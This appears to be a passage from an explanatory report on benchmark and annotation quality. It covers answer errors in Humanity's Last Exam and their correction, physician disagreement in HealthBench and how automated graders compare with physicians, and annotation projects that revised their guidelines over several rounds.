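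Questions in Humanity's Last Exam were supposed to have one undisputed answer, so a question is defective if published evidence directly contradicts its answer, even if the contributor can defend it. The answer may still be correct, because the contradicting paper may be mistaken or out of date.

### Why the organisers found a lower rate

The organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Several reviewers examined each question, and its author could reply. In several cases, confirming the answer required something only one reviewer knew of, such as a decades-old paper.

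When the organisers instead counted every question to which at least one expert objected, a method they consider close to FutureHouse's, the rate rose from 18% to 25%. How disagreements are settled therefore accounts for 7 of the 11 percentage points between the two results. The remaining 4 points only slightly exceed FutureHouse's margin of error, and the two reviews covered different sets of questions.

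They also used different definitions of an error. The organisers point out that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders cannot easily check against published work. Some multiple-choice questions also ask only for the most plausible of the listed options, but some outside reviewers looked for an independent source for the answer.

A question about what adult snakeflies have been recorded eating illustrates the second problem. The benchmark's answer is nectar, but FutureHouse could not find a source for this. The contributor's rationale cites unnamed papers and rules out several other options because they exist only in New Zealand, where no snakefly has been found. That still leaves fungus as well as nectar, so the question needs evidence that snakeflies eat nectar, and the organisers' argument about plausible options does not fully justify the answer.

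The 18% figure is probably the better estimate of how many answers remain in dispute after a fair discussion, although authors defending their own questions may have persuaded some reviewers too easily. The 29% figure better reflects how often a well-read scientist could reasonably object to the answer. Both are much too high for a benchmark whose questions are supposed to have a single correct answer.

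The organisers estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole benchmark. Before release, they recruited students from leading American universities to solve 200 questions in full. They removed or revised questions with the kinds of fault the students found, then repeated the exercise with another 200. With a sample of 200 questions, chance alone could move the estimate by about 5 percentage points in either direction.

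This rate could arise without many careless contributors. About 19% of the attempts passed the model filter. If every question with a wrong answer passed, and review left the proportion unchanged, wrong answers in about 3% of the original attempts would produce a rate of 15.4%. The calculation is rough because an expert's disagreement does not always mean an error and contributors could try several versions of a question. But 3% is plausible, because *Beyond Accuracy* found wrong answers for 2 of 73 ordinary exam questions.

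The students' results also suggest that reviewers approved faulty questions more because of the instructions they were given than because of any general lack of expertise. The reviewers had graduate degrees and worked in their own fields, but they did not have to solve the questions. The students, who had to solve them, found faults in questions that reviewers had approved. A reviewer who accepted the oganesson question after a quick look at its rationale may have understood the guideline and followed it exactly. Quizzes and gold items based on that guideline would not have exposed the problem, since they test whether reviewers follow it.

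Reviewers' expertise would still limit what a better protocol could achieve. A biology degree does not make someone an expert on snakeflies, and even reviewers who were examining the questions closely missed the decades-old paper. Full verification would therefore need more time and, for some questions, a specialist in a much narrower field.

### Corrected versions

FutureHouse released a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that both Crow and human experts had validated. A team from the Chinese technology company Alibaba then rechecked the whole benchmark. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes their protocol, which reversed the original burden of proof by requiring positive evidence that each question's wording and answer were correct.

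Outside specialists first judged each question, answer and rationale, while AI models made repeated attempts at the question. Alibaba's experts then decided whether to accept the question. If a faulty question seemed repairable, two teams of specialists independently proposed corrections, and Alibaba's experts chose between them or combined them. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

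Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the rationale, which is not used in scoring, so the total is not a count of wrong answers. To measure the effect on scores, Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions and separately examined those whose wording or answer had changed.

| Model | Changed questions, before correction | Changed questions, after correction | All questions, before | All questions, after |
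|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 50.2% | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.9% | 47.5% | 24.9% | 36.4% |

For most of the models, the gains imply that about 26% of the text-only questions had their wording or answer changed. GPT-5.2 solved about 40% of the unchanged questions and 52.5% of the corrected ones, as expected from the selection effect. Many of the faulty questions had apparently entered the benchmark because of their errors, and were easier than the rest once corrected.

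The errors had also made the models look more overconfident than they were. On the changed questions, a measure of the gap between GPT-5.2's stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 63 to 28 after correction.

Some of the improvement may come from the correction process. Models' failures helped identify questions for rechecking, so those questions would have started with low scores. Models also suggested some of the repairs, which could have favoured answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions.

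Some corrections were straightforward. One answer placed the cause of a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements, in the wrong part of the brain. Other corrections are debatable. One question concerned a technique in which one AI model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece, and asked for the acceptance rate when both models are identical. The original answer was "less than 1", because computer chips introduce small rounding differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who has run the test might still prefer the original. The question would be clearer if it specified either the theoretical rate or the rate on real hardware.

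The original organisers are maintaining their own updated version, HLE-Rolling. Scale Labs dates one release to 17 September 2026 and says it followed a year of internal checks and feedback from outside experts. The organisers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their private set. If they counted questions as easy because models answered them correctly, they removed questions whose answers were probably right. The replacements would then need a full check of their answers to avoid concentrating errors again.

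## Physicians grading chatbot answers in HealthBench

HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, uses criteria instead of the fixed answers in Humanity's Last Exam, because a chatbot can answer a patient well in many ways. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and the tested system writes the next reply in each. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, OpenAI developed the benchmark with 262 physicians from 60 countries. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the conversations cover 26 medical specialties and 49 languages.

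The physicians wrote roughly 48,000 criteria. Each one describes something an answer might do and is worth between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is the total for the criteria it meets divided by the highest possible total. If a conversation has criteria worth +9, +5 and −8, an answer that meets the first and the last scores 1 out of 14.

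Whether an answer meets a criterion is a separate question from whether the answer is good. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapts part of HealthBench for Japan, reproduces the automated grader's instructions, which illustrate this with the criterion "Is overly verbose". The criterion carries negative points, and a concise answer should be labelled "not met" even though concision is good. To meet a criterion, an answer must also satisfy every part of it, except for items that follow words such as "for example". A physician who overlooked either rule could give the wrong label even if their medical judgement was correct.

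### How often the physicians disagreed

To check GPT-4.1's grading, OpenAI had physicians judge answers using 34 criteria that each apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the resulting 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one answer paired with one criterion.

The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They chose "met" 77% of the time, so two physicians labelling at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha is therefore roughly 0.38.

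Borgohain and Mariathas also cite OpenAI's own figures, in which agreement between physicians, and between physicians and GPT-4.1, ranged from 55% to 75%. These look like macro F1 scores and are probably not shares of matching labels, because disagreement within HealthBench's seven themes ranges from 19% to 30%, so 70% to 81% of cases matched. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", giving the rarer label equal weight. Between physicians, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across the themes.

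OpenAI describes disagreement among the physicians as "inherent in the exercise". It lists possible causes, including ambiguous criteria, ambiguous conversations, differences in specialty and risk tolerance, and different readings of the instructions. Some of these would be much easier to remove than others, so it matters how much each contributes.

### Dividing up the variance

Borgohain and Mariathas used variance decomposition, which divides the total spread in a set of numbers among its possible sources. They counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, which gave the labels a total variance of 0.181. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much of this variance arose because some physicians chose "met" more often than others, and how much arose because answers met some criteria more often than others. The remainder was the variance that neither source explained.

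| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The rate of choosing "met" had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points across physicians and about 17 points across criteria.

Borgohain and Mariathas use the terms of *Noise* to interpret the physicians' 2.4% as level noise and the whole remainder as pattern noise and occasion noise. If they are right, more than four-fifths of the variation in the labels would be noise unrelated to a physician's general strictness.

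### What the remainder contains

The remainder cannot all be noise, because the model has no term for the case being graded. Suppose two physicians apply one criterion to ten answers and agree that five clearly meet it and five clearly don't. Both choose "met" half the time, so differences between physicians explain none of the variance. Differences between criteria explain none either, because there is only one. The model would put 100% of the variance in the remainder, even though the physicians never disagreed.

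The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. Two labels have a variance of 0.5 if they differ and 0 if they match. About 22% of pairs differ, so the average variance within a case is 0.11. Subtracting the 0.004 that comes from physicians' general strictness leaves about 0.106, or 59% of the total. The other 23 percentage points of the remainder come from differences between cases on which the physicians agreed, such as when one answer sends a patient to hospital and another doesn't.

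Disagreement is still the largest part of the variance after this correction, but some of it probably comes from consistent differences in physicians' thresholds for choosing "met". If their rates of choosing "met" have a standard deviation of 7 points, two random physicians will differ by about 7 points on average. Like doctors A and B, they would disagree on about 7% of cases even if they ranked every answer identically. That is a third of the observed disagreement, although the physician's share of the variance is only 2.4%.

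Physicians also seem to be strict about different things. When Borgohain and Mariathas let each physician's strictness vary by criterion, that variation accounted for about half of the variance they had attributed to the criteria. A few unusual graders don't explain the disagreement, since removing the votes of the seven physicians with the most extreme grading habits lowered it by only 0.06 percentage points.

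Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of cases, so when they disagreed, it is unclear which one held the unusual view or how a larger group would have voted. A disagreement rate of 22% could arise if one physician in eight dissented on every case (2 × 1/8 × 7/8 = 0.22), in which case a panel of five would settle nearly every case. The same rate could arise if physicians were evenly divided on 44% of cases and unanimous on the rest, and adding graders would then only confirm that opinion was divided.

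No physician graded the same case twice, so the data cannot separate occasion noise, where a physician grades the same case differently at different times, from stable differences of opinion between physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could make up 20% to 40% of the remainder. They base this on a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice and agreed with their own earlier diagnosis in only 53% of cases of atypia, a borderline finding. Physicians grading chatbot answers may be more or less consistent than those pathologists. Borgohain and Mariathas consider the most urgent next step to be giving physicians some cases twice without telling them.

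The data also provide little evidence about whether physicians agree more within their own specialty. Borgohain and Mariathas didn't know the physicians' specialties, so they had an AI model assign a specialty to each conversation and then gave each physician the one that came up most often. On average, that specialty accounted for only 42% of the conversations a physician graded. An eye doctor who had mostly received general questions would count as a family doctor. The analysis found no effect of matching specialties, but it could easily have missed one because so many physicians were probably in the wrong group, as Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge.

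### Missing information and medical uncertainty

Their most useful result comes from tags that physicians had attached to some conversations in a separate process. The tags distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Reducible uncertainty comes from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, as when a user asks whether it is safe to double a dose but doesn't name the medicine. Irreducible uncertainty is genuine medical uncertainty, as when good studies of a treatment conflict. The tagged conversations supplied 8,526 cases.

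| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds of disagreement relative to "none" (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

Missing information plausibly causes disagreement because each physician fills the gap with a different assumption. For example, one might imagine a healthy adult taking the double dose and another a frail patient with kidney disease, so they judge the same reassuring answer differently. When the medical evidence itself conflicts, both physicians may know this and agree on whether the answer acknowledges it. They might still disagree about how to treat the patient, but the criterion doesn't cover that.

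A second set of tags, covering 3,230 cases, supports the same conclusion. Physicians disagreed in 35.3% of cases where the conversation lacked enough context for a good answer, compared with 25.8% where it had enough.

Borgohain and Mariathas stress that the uncertainty tags explain only about 3% of the variance in disagreement. This figure is small because of how they measured disagreement. With two graders, each case counts as either 0 or 1, and whether a particular pair splits is largely chance, so even a large difference in rates, such as 28% against 13%, explains little of the variance. Still, if the conversations with missing information had produced disagreement at the same rate as the others, the overall rate among the tagged cases would have fallen from 19.2% to 13.3%, removing nearly a third of the disagreements.

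It is uncertain whether adding the missing information would achieve this, because nobody changed the conversations and had physicians grade them again. The figure of 2.55 matches the raw percentages exactly, so it is not adjusted for other differences between the groups, such as which criteria the physicians applied. The tagged cases also have the same average disagreement as HealthBench's theme on hedging (how a chatbot expresses uncertainty), which suggests that they all come from that theme.

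### Is the disagreement inherent?

Several of these findings support OpenAI's view that disagreement is inherent in the task. Physicians disagreed in 13% of cases even when the conversation contained no tagged uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict disagreement from visible features, including the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion. Their best model scored 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. But occasional slips by physicians on every kind of case would produce the same result, and extra graders could correct those slips.

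The findings on uncertainty count against the strongest version of OpenAI's view, that physicians disagree because medicine itself is uncertain. Agreement also varies with the task. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians judge short answers to 200 exam-style questions as correct or incorrect. The physicians never discussed the task or trained together, yet the average kappa between pairs of them was 0.61. This is well above HealthBench's 0.38, though kappa and alpha from different tasks aren't strictly comparable. The physicians could see a reference answer, and exam questions usually contain all the necessary facts.

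Some of HealthBench's criteria are also faulty. Hisada and colleagues had Japanese physicians review 79 adapted conversations, and about a third of the 67 items they flagged had problems that were already in the original. In a conversation with a breastfeeding mother taking an antidepressant, one criterion deducted 10 points for suggesting that she split or skip a dose without consulting her psychiatrist, while another awarded 7 points for suggesting that she split or skip a dose. In a different conversation, a criterion deducted 8 points for telling the user what to do when the ambulance arrived, which is good advice. Another criterion was cut off and read "Uses heavily technical terms like."

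Hisada and colleagues attribute the contradictions to how OpenAI merged criteria from several physicians without reconciling them. A physician who follows such a list faithfully will give misleading scores. But these faults probably don't explain the 22.5% disagreement, because they occur in criteria written for individual conversations, and the physicians in that analysis applied the 34 shared criteria.

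### What human agreement shows about an automated grader

GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' labels, within the range physicians reached with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that disagreement among physicians limits the score any grader can achieve. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) had already proposed that agreement between annotators is roughly the upper limit on an automatic classifier's performance.

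Disagreement between physicians limits how often a grader can match their labels, but the limit is higher than the rate at which physicians agree with each other. Two physicians gave the same label in 78% of HealthBench cases. A grader that always gave the agreed label would match both physicians in those cases and one of the two in the other 22%, so it would match 89% of all labels. No real grader would get that far, since physicians sometimes agree by chance, but GPT-4.1's score does not show that it had reached the limit. On the same assumptions, the highest possible macro F1 would be about 0.86.

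A grader can also exceed human agreement while being less accurate than the humans. Doctors C and D from the first section each mislabel 11% of answers at random. Suppose an automated grader mislabels 15%.

| Share of matching labels | Doctor C | Automated grader |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the correct labels | 89% | 85% |
| Compared with doctor D | 80% | 77% |

The grader makes more errors than either doctor, but one could truthfully report that it "exceeds agreement between doctors", because it matches the correct labels 85% of the time and the two doctors match each other only 80% of the time. A fair comparison tests the doctor and the grader against the same labels, as each row of the table does.

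In a 2026 study, Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, and each automated grader with the majority of all ten. In another study that year, Hisada and colleagues had two physicians grade 911 items independently, then settled their disagreements to make reference labels.

| Study and measure | Two physicians with each other | Physicians with the pooled labels | Best automated grader with the pooled labels |
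|---|---|---|---|
| Philipp and colleagues (kappa) | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Hisada and colleagues (macro F1) | 0.76 | 0.86 and 0.90 | 0.85 |

In both studies, the best grader looks better than a physician in the first column and slightly worse in the second. Hisada's physicians look better than they should in the second column because the reference set included their own labels. Philipp and colleagues avoided this by leaving the tested physician's labels out of the reference set. The difference between 0.71 and 0.69 is well within the margin of error, so their best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, was about as good as a typical physician on this task.

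Hisada and colleagues tested nine automated graders against the reference labels, and all nine exceeded the 0.76 agreement between physicians. They also ran graders in English on 52 cases with OpenAI's original physician labels. There the graders scored 0.67, below the 0.73 agreement between physicians. The sample is small, but the graders' advantage disappeared on these original labels, in which nobody had settled disagreements.

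Comparing an automated grader with individual physicians can also favour the grader if the two are scored against different reference labels. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), an automated grader reached a macro F1 of 0.93 against the majority label of three physicians, while individual physicians averaged 0.90. But each physician was scored against labels from only the other two, with a fourth physician deciding where those two disagreed. The two sets of reference labels may differ in quality, so the 0.03 difference is weak evidence that the grader was better.

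A grader trained on physicians' labels can agree with physicians more closely than they agree with each other, because it learns their habits. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups of Chinese physicians on 82,500 judgements of whether an answer met a criterion. One group was mostly doctors still in training, and the other was mostly qualified specialists. The average macro F1 between the groups was 0.77, while a small model trained on physicians' labels averaged 0.83 with the two groups. If physicians share a misconception, such a model will probably learn that too. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports a similar effect for EEG recordings. Its models exceeded the usual agreement between experts on a dataset labelled by a single team, which the researchers attribute to a model's ability to learn one team's judgement.

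A grader can match the level of agreement between humans and still use a different threshold for marking a criterion as met. Zheng and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, which had not been trained on their labels. Its macro F1 with the physicians averaged 0.76, almost the same as the 0.77 between the two physician groups. But GPT-5.1 marked only 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the physician groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%. Switching from physicians to GPT-5.1 would therefore sharply lower every system's score, even if the answers stayed the same. Rankings were steadier, with GPT-5.1 and the physician-trained model sharing four of their top five systems.

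Two graders can give an answer the same label for different reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared AI judges' and clinicians' assessments of whether medical chatbot answers were incomplete. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same main omission in only 24.6% of pairs and entirely different ones in 30.2%. A developer who used the judge's explanations to improve a chatbot would often fix something the clinician had not complained about.

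Agreement figures usually leave out the items a physician declines to judge. In the study by Philipp and colleagues, physicians could abstain if they lacked the expertise. The typical physician did so for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest, while Gemini 3 Flash never abstained. Four of the five models that graded their own answers rated them 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than unrelated models did. A single agreement score would not show the difference in abstention or the models' preference for their own answers.

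Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a more direct test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It estimates the probability that a model's label is at least as good as a randomly chosen human annotator's, for example at least as close to the majority. The test requires at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items. Only about 1,700 HealthBench cases have three or more graders, and the test would not work on them unless the same physicians had graded enough of the same cases.

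## Projects that rewrote their guidelines in rounds

When annotators read a guideline differently, a project can rewrite it and test the new version, as Google Health's dermatology team did. Several recent projects recorded agreement after each round of rewriting. Agreement usually rose, but a clearer guideline is only one possible reason. By the later rounds, the annotators had also gained practice and discussed the difficult cases, and the revision may have made the task easier.

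### The procedure

*Thomson*, a technical report on an AI model for legal, tax and news work, includes a workflow for collecting labels from domain experts. Its developers offer the workflow as a template based on experience, not as the result of an experiment. Combined with the stopping rules of other projects, it runs as follows:

1. Draft the guideline and check it for common flaws.
2. Have several annotators label a small sample independently.
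3. Calculate agreement for each question separately.
4. Discuss the items with the most disagreement.
5. Rewrite the rules that caused it.
6. Have the annotators label a fresh sample using the new version.
7. Repeat until agreement on a fresh sample reaches a target set in advance.

For the first step, *Thomson* recommends that an AI model draft the guideline and a person revise it against a list of eight common flaws, including unclear rating scales and unwarranted assumptions about what annotators know. A model then checks for remaining flaws. This reserves expensive expert time for problems that appear only when people apply the guideline.

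The small sample should contain many difficult cases, because an ordinary sample may have too few to expose a gap in the guidelines. Annotators have to label it before they discuss it, because otherwise they may adopt the most confident person's reading, and the team won't find out that the wording allowed another. *Thomson* also advises naming a neutral expert in advance to settle deadlocks, so that the outcome doesn't depend on who argues longest. After the main round of labelling, the annotators reconsider only the items they disagreed on.

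Projects set different targets. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024) aims for a kappa of at least 0.5, which the team must reach on its first attempt at a new sample. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI tutors, requires each annotator to reach 80% agreement with gold labels on a pilot round of 30 items, or 15 in one stage of the project. With 30 items, an annotator whose long-run accuracy is only 75% has about a one-in-three chance of passing.

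Some projects do not use their pilot labels as data. According to *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), which covers Chinese court decisions, a pilot is meant to show whether annotators can apply the guideline and which labels and rules need work. Discarding the pilot labels also keeps early misreadings out of the final dataset.

### One rule before and after revision

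An enthymeme is an argument that leaves a premise or the conclusion unstated. Someone who refuses a COVID vaccine "because one day I want to have babies" leaves out the premise that vaccines cause infertility. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) had annotators look for enthymemes in tweets about immigration and COVID-19, but only where the unstated part was controversial. While developing the guideline, the team repeatedly revisited what counted as "controversial".

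| | Rule for the unstated part of the argument |
|---|---|
| Before | It should concern immigration or COVID-19. |
| After | It must be capable of swaying people's opinions, behaviour or view of the facts on immigration or COVID-19. A list of subtopics gives examples of what counts. |

Under the old rule, annotators had to decide for themselves how to label tweets that made abstract political claims tied to neither topic. The new wording is still partly what Laux and colleagues would call a standard, since people can differ over what might sway opinion. Any gain in consistency probably comes mostly from the list of subtopics. The final guideline also requires the unstated part to take a side. If it is neutral, the correct label is "none", even if it completes the argument.

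### Agreement round by round

Three master's students in linguistics helped develop this guideline using 156 tweets, divided into one set of 36 and three sets of 40. They labelled each set independently and then met to discuss it. Agreement on whether a tweet contained an enthymeme was barely better than chance in the first set (alpha = 0.018). From the second set onwards, the students also had to write out the premises and conclusion of each argument, and agreement improved. It rose most in the third set (alpha = 0.454), after the team had narrowed the scope.

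In the fourth set, alpha fell to 0.310. Pastor and Oostdijk trace the drop to one student, Annotator 1, who produced streaks of reconstructed arguments that were off-topic or broke the required structure, often towards the end of a set. They suspect fatigue or overload and left this student out of the main campaign.

This explanation does not fit the labels well. In the fourth set, Annotators 1 and 3 agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.746. Since alpha for three people is roughly the average of the three pairs, the other two pairs must have averaged only about 0.1, and both include Annotator 2. Annotator 1 may have written poor reconstructions, but most of the disagreement about labels was between Annotator 2 and the other two. With 40 tweets in a set, chance can easily move alpha by 0.2 in either direction, so the fall may mean little, but the rise from 0.018 to 0.454 is too large to attribute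 to chance.

Cheng and colleagues kept a fuller record. For each task, three research assistants labelled a sample, discussed their disagreements, and relabelled the items in a different order. Once agreement was high enough, they moved to a new sample. They wrote up their guideline only at the end. The table gives the average kappa between the assistants for five of the tasks.

| Task | First sample, first attempt | First sample, last attempt | Second sample, first attempt | Third sample, first attempt | Main sample |
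|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent of each turn in a customer-service dialogue | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Whether a turn causes the dialogue to break down | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Type of business proposal | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Attributes mentioned in a product review | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Whether a product description conveys a sense of connectedness | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

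For dialogue intent, kappa rose from 0.128 to 0.61, and most of the gain carried over to new conversations. For business proposals, discussing the first 50 raised kappa from 0.46 to 0.83 on those same proposals, but kappa was only 0.40 on the next sample. The assistants had settled the answers to particular proposals, or remembered them, without learning a rule that worked on others. Agreement on first attempts at new proposals hardly improved, so reporting only the second attempt at the same proposals would have greatly overstated the project's success.

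Projects also have to measure agreement separately for each question, because a single average can hide a weak result. On the main sample of product descriptions, the assistants agreed well on whether a description conveyed connectedness, but their kappa for which kind it conveyed was only 0.52.

Agreement can keep rising after the rules stop changing. *SciEval* (2026), a benchmark built from school science materials, reports an initial kappa of 0.227, which rose to 0.724 after two meetings led by a senior researcher. It reached 0.858 during the full annotation of 221 lessons. The decision rules were fixed by then, so either practice helped or the remaining lessons were easier.

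### Testing the guideline on new annotators

A project can test whether the text itself improved by giving the final guideline to people who did not help write it, practise on the pilot items or hear the discussions. A full test needs two randomly assigned groups of newcomers and one set of items that nobody has seen.

| Comparison on the new items | What the difference in agreement estimates |
|---|---|
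| Newcomers with the final guideline against newcomers with the first draft | The effect of the text |
| The original team against newcomers with the final guideline | The effect of practice and discussion |

Another group of newcomers could practise on the pilot items without meeting, which would separate the effect of practice from the effect of discussion. The newcomers' labels should also be compared with the original team's, because the newcomers might agree with one another on a reading the team did not intend.

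This design does not separate the effect of clearer guidelines from the effect of an easier task. When Pastor and Oostdijk narrowed the scope, they removed a source of confusion, but they also excluded some arguments that annotators might have reconstructed before. Someone has to check the items whose correct label changed to decide whether the new labels still measure what the project intended.

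Cheng and colleagues ran part of this test by giving the final guidelines to three other research assistants, whom they call crowd workers. The original assistants, whom they call annotation experts although they were undergraduates, agreed with one another more closely than the newcomers did in every task. For dialogue intent, the original team's kappa rose from 0.13 on its first attempt to 0.61, while the newcomers' kappa was 0.23. If the two groups were equally able and the samples equally hard, the rewritten guidelines account for roughly a fifth of the original team's gain, and practice and discussion for the rest.

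That estimate is rough, since no newcomers used the first draft, and the original team's first attempt covered only 81 turns from five conversations. A test with GPT-4o provides separate evidence that the text helped. Cheng and colleagues gave the model either a guideline adapted in one go from existing research or the one their team had refined. In all six tasks, the refined guideline brought the model's labels closer to the team's, raising kappa by 0.1 to 0.5. The model had no access to the team's meetings, so this improvement must have come from the text. For dialogue intent, however, kappa was still only 0.335 with the refined guideline.

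Cheng and colleagues found that most of the models they tested on dialogue intent agreed better with the newcomers than with the original team. They suggest that models and newcomers make the same mistakes because neither has access to the team's unwritten rules. If so, many of the "mistakes" are reasonable readings of an incomplete guideline.

Newcomers do better in other projects. For *ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI investment advisors, two annotators who had not helped to write the rubric scored 30 randomly chosen episodes. Their agreement was 0.9 for logic and 0.78 for realism, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for the original pair. The sample is small, but the result suggests that new annotators can understand a rubric they did not help to write. It may have helped that domain experts had audited this rubric and that it included example answers for points on its scales.

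The main enthymeme campaign was a weaker test, because its annotators had passed a screening task, attended a two-hour argumentation session, gone through the guideline as a group and received feedback on a practice batch. Groups of three reached an overall alpha of 0.516 on whether a tweet contained an enthymeme, slightly above the best development round. Under the same guideline, alpha ranged from 0.324 to 0.759 between batches of tweets. Pastor and Oostdijk attribute the variation to who was in each group, and the two highest figures did come from the same three people. But another group's alpha ranged from 0.335 to 0.571 across three batches, more than chance would usually produce, so the tweets or the occasion probably mattered too.

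### Agreement and correctness

Discussion can lead a team to share a mistake. Suppose one annotator labels 80% of yes-or-no items correctly and another labels 90% correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 74% of the items (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). If a meeting leads them to adopt the same misreading, so that the first also makes every error the second makes, they agree on 90% even though neither has become more accurate.

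Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025, *Annotating the Annotators*) could check for this because an expert supervised their project throughout. Annotators at two companies looked for 22 persuasion techniques in memes, such as name-calling and oversimplified causes. Two people labelled each meme independently, then met a third, the consolidator, to agree on the final labels. Every week the expert relabelled about 100 of the finished memes, reported which techniques the annotators had missed or misapplied, and met the team to discuss them. These meetings corrected the annotators' understanding during the main labelling, whereas the other projects had revised their written guidelines beforehand.

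In the larger team, higher agreement between annotators in a given week did not reliably mean that their labels matched the expert's. Bassi and colleagues conclude that agreement alone is a poor sign of correctness. The principle is sound, but this evidence for it is limited because there were only about 13 weekly figures, so even a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. Also, "correct" here means the judgement of a single expert on a task that leaves some room for interpretation.

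The meetings between annotators improved the labels by that standard. Before the meetings, an individual annotator's average kappa with the expert ranged from 0.13 to 0.38 across the weeks. The labels they agreed on in the meetings had a kappa of 0.46 to 0.61.

The expert found 1,102 missed techniques, 706 labels for techniques that were not there, and 193 cases where the annotators had marked the right words but named the wrong technique. Errors were significantly less common after the first week. Incorrect labels tended to rise sharply for one technique, such as repetition, and fall after the next feedback session, which suggests that the annotators had misunderstood a definition and then learned it. Some of those increases might have reversed without feedback. Missed techniques stayed common throughout the campaign. A better definition helps only if an annotator notices that something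 in the meme needs a label, so projects with many omissions may need shorter sessions or a checklist more than another rewrite of the guidelines.

### Criteria that change during grading

The procedure assumes that a project's leaders know what they want and only have to express it clearly. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites Shankar and colleagues (2024), who had experts refine evaluation criteria by grading a language model's outputs. Shankar and colleagues argue that criteria change as people grade. Graders need criteria before they can begin, but they learn what they care about by seeing real outputs.

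The chatbot company from the first section could easily have this experience. After reviewing 30 answers, a doctor reads one that is medically safe but so alarming that a patient might stop taking a necessary medicine. The doctor now thinks frightening language can be harmful and starts to flag it, but earlier answers with the same fault remain unflagged. If one of those answers came up again as a hidden repeat, the doctor would look inconsistent, despite having changed a criterion for a good reason.

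The enthymeme project used this process. Its students began without detailed rules, invented their own categories, sorted cases from easy to hard, and refined the categories with each set. The rule about controversial content came out of those discussions. In a project that needs one fixed policy, labels made before the last revision may follow different criteria from later ones, so someone has to relabel the early items or leave them out. A doctor who finds a new kind of harm should also report it, so that the company can decide whether to include it for everyone.

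### Disagreement worth keeping

Repeated revision can also remove legitimate disagreement. A team trying to reach a target alpha has an incentive to write rules that settle every dispute, even where two readings are equally reasonable. One tweet in the enthymeme project mocked the "choice" between vaccination and the freedom to travel. One annotator reconstructed the unstated conclusion that there was no real choice, and two others saw no enthymeme. Pastor and Oostdijk regard this as a genuine difference in how people use common sense, which a stricter rule would only hide.

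They argue that such differences are useful for training AI. They trained one model on majority labels and another on probabilities estimated from all the annotators' labels. On the test set, the first model found 61% of the enthymemes and the second found 71%, a difference of five tweets (31 and 36 out of about 51). On the larger development set, the second model found slightly fewer than the first, 65% compared with 67%, although its overall score was better on both sets. The two models also used different training objectives, so the experiment offers only weak support for keeping disagreement in the labels.

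The objection is weak when a project uses what Röttger and colleagues call a prescriptive guideline, because its rules are meant to settle disputes. It is stronger when a project claims to measure something open to interpretation, such as what a writer meant.

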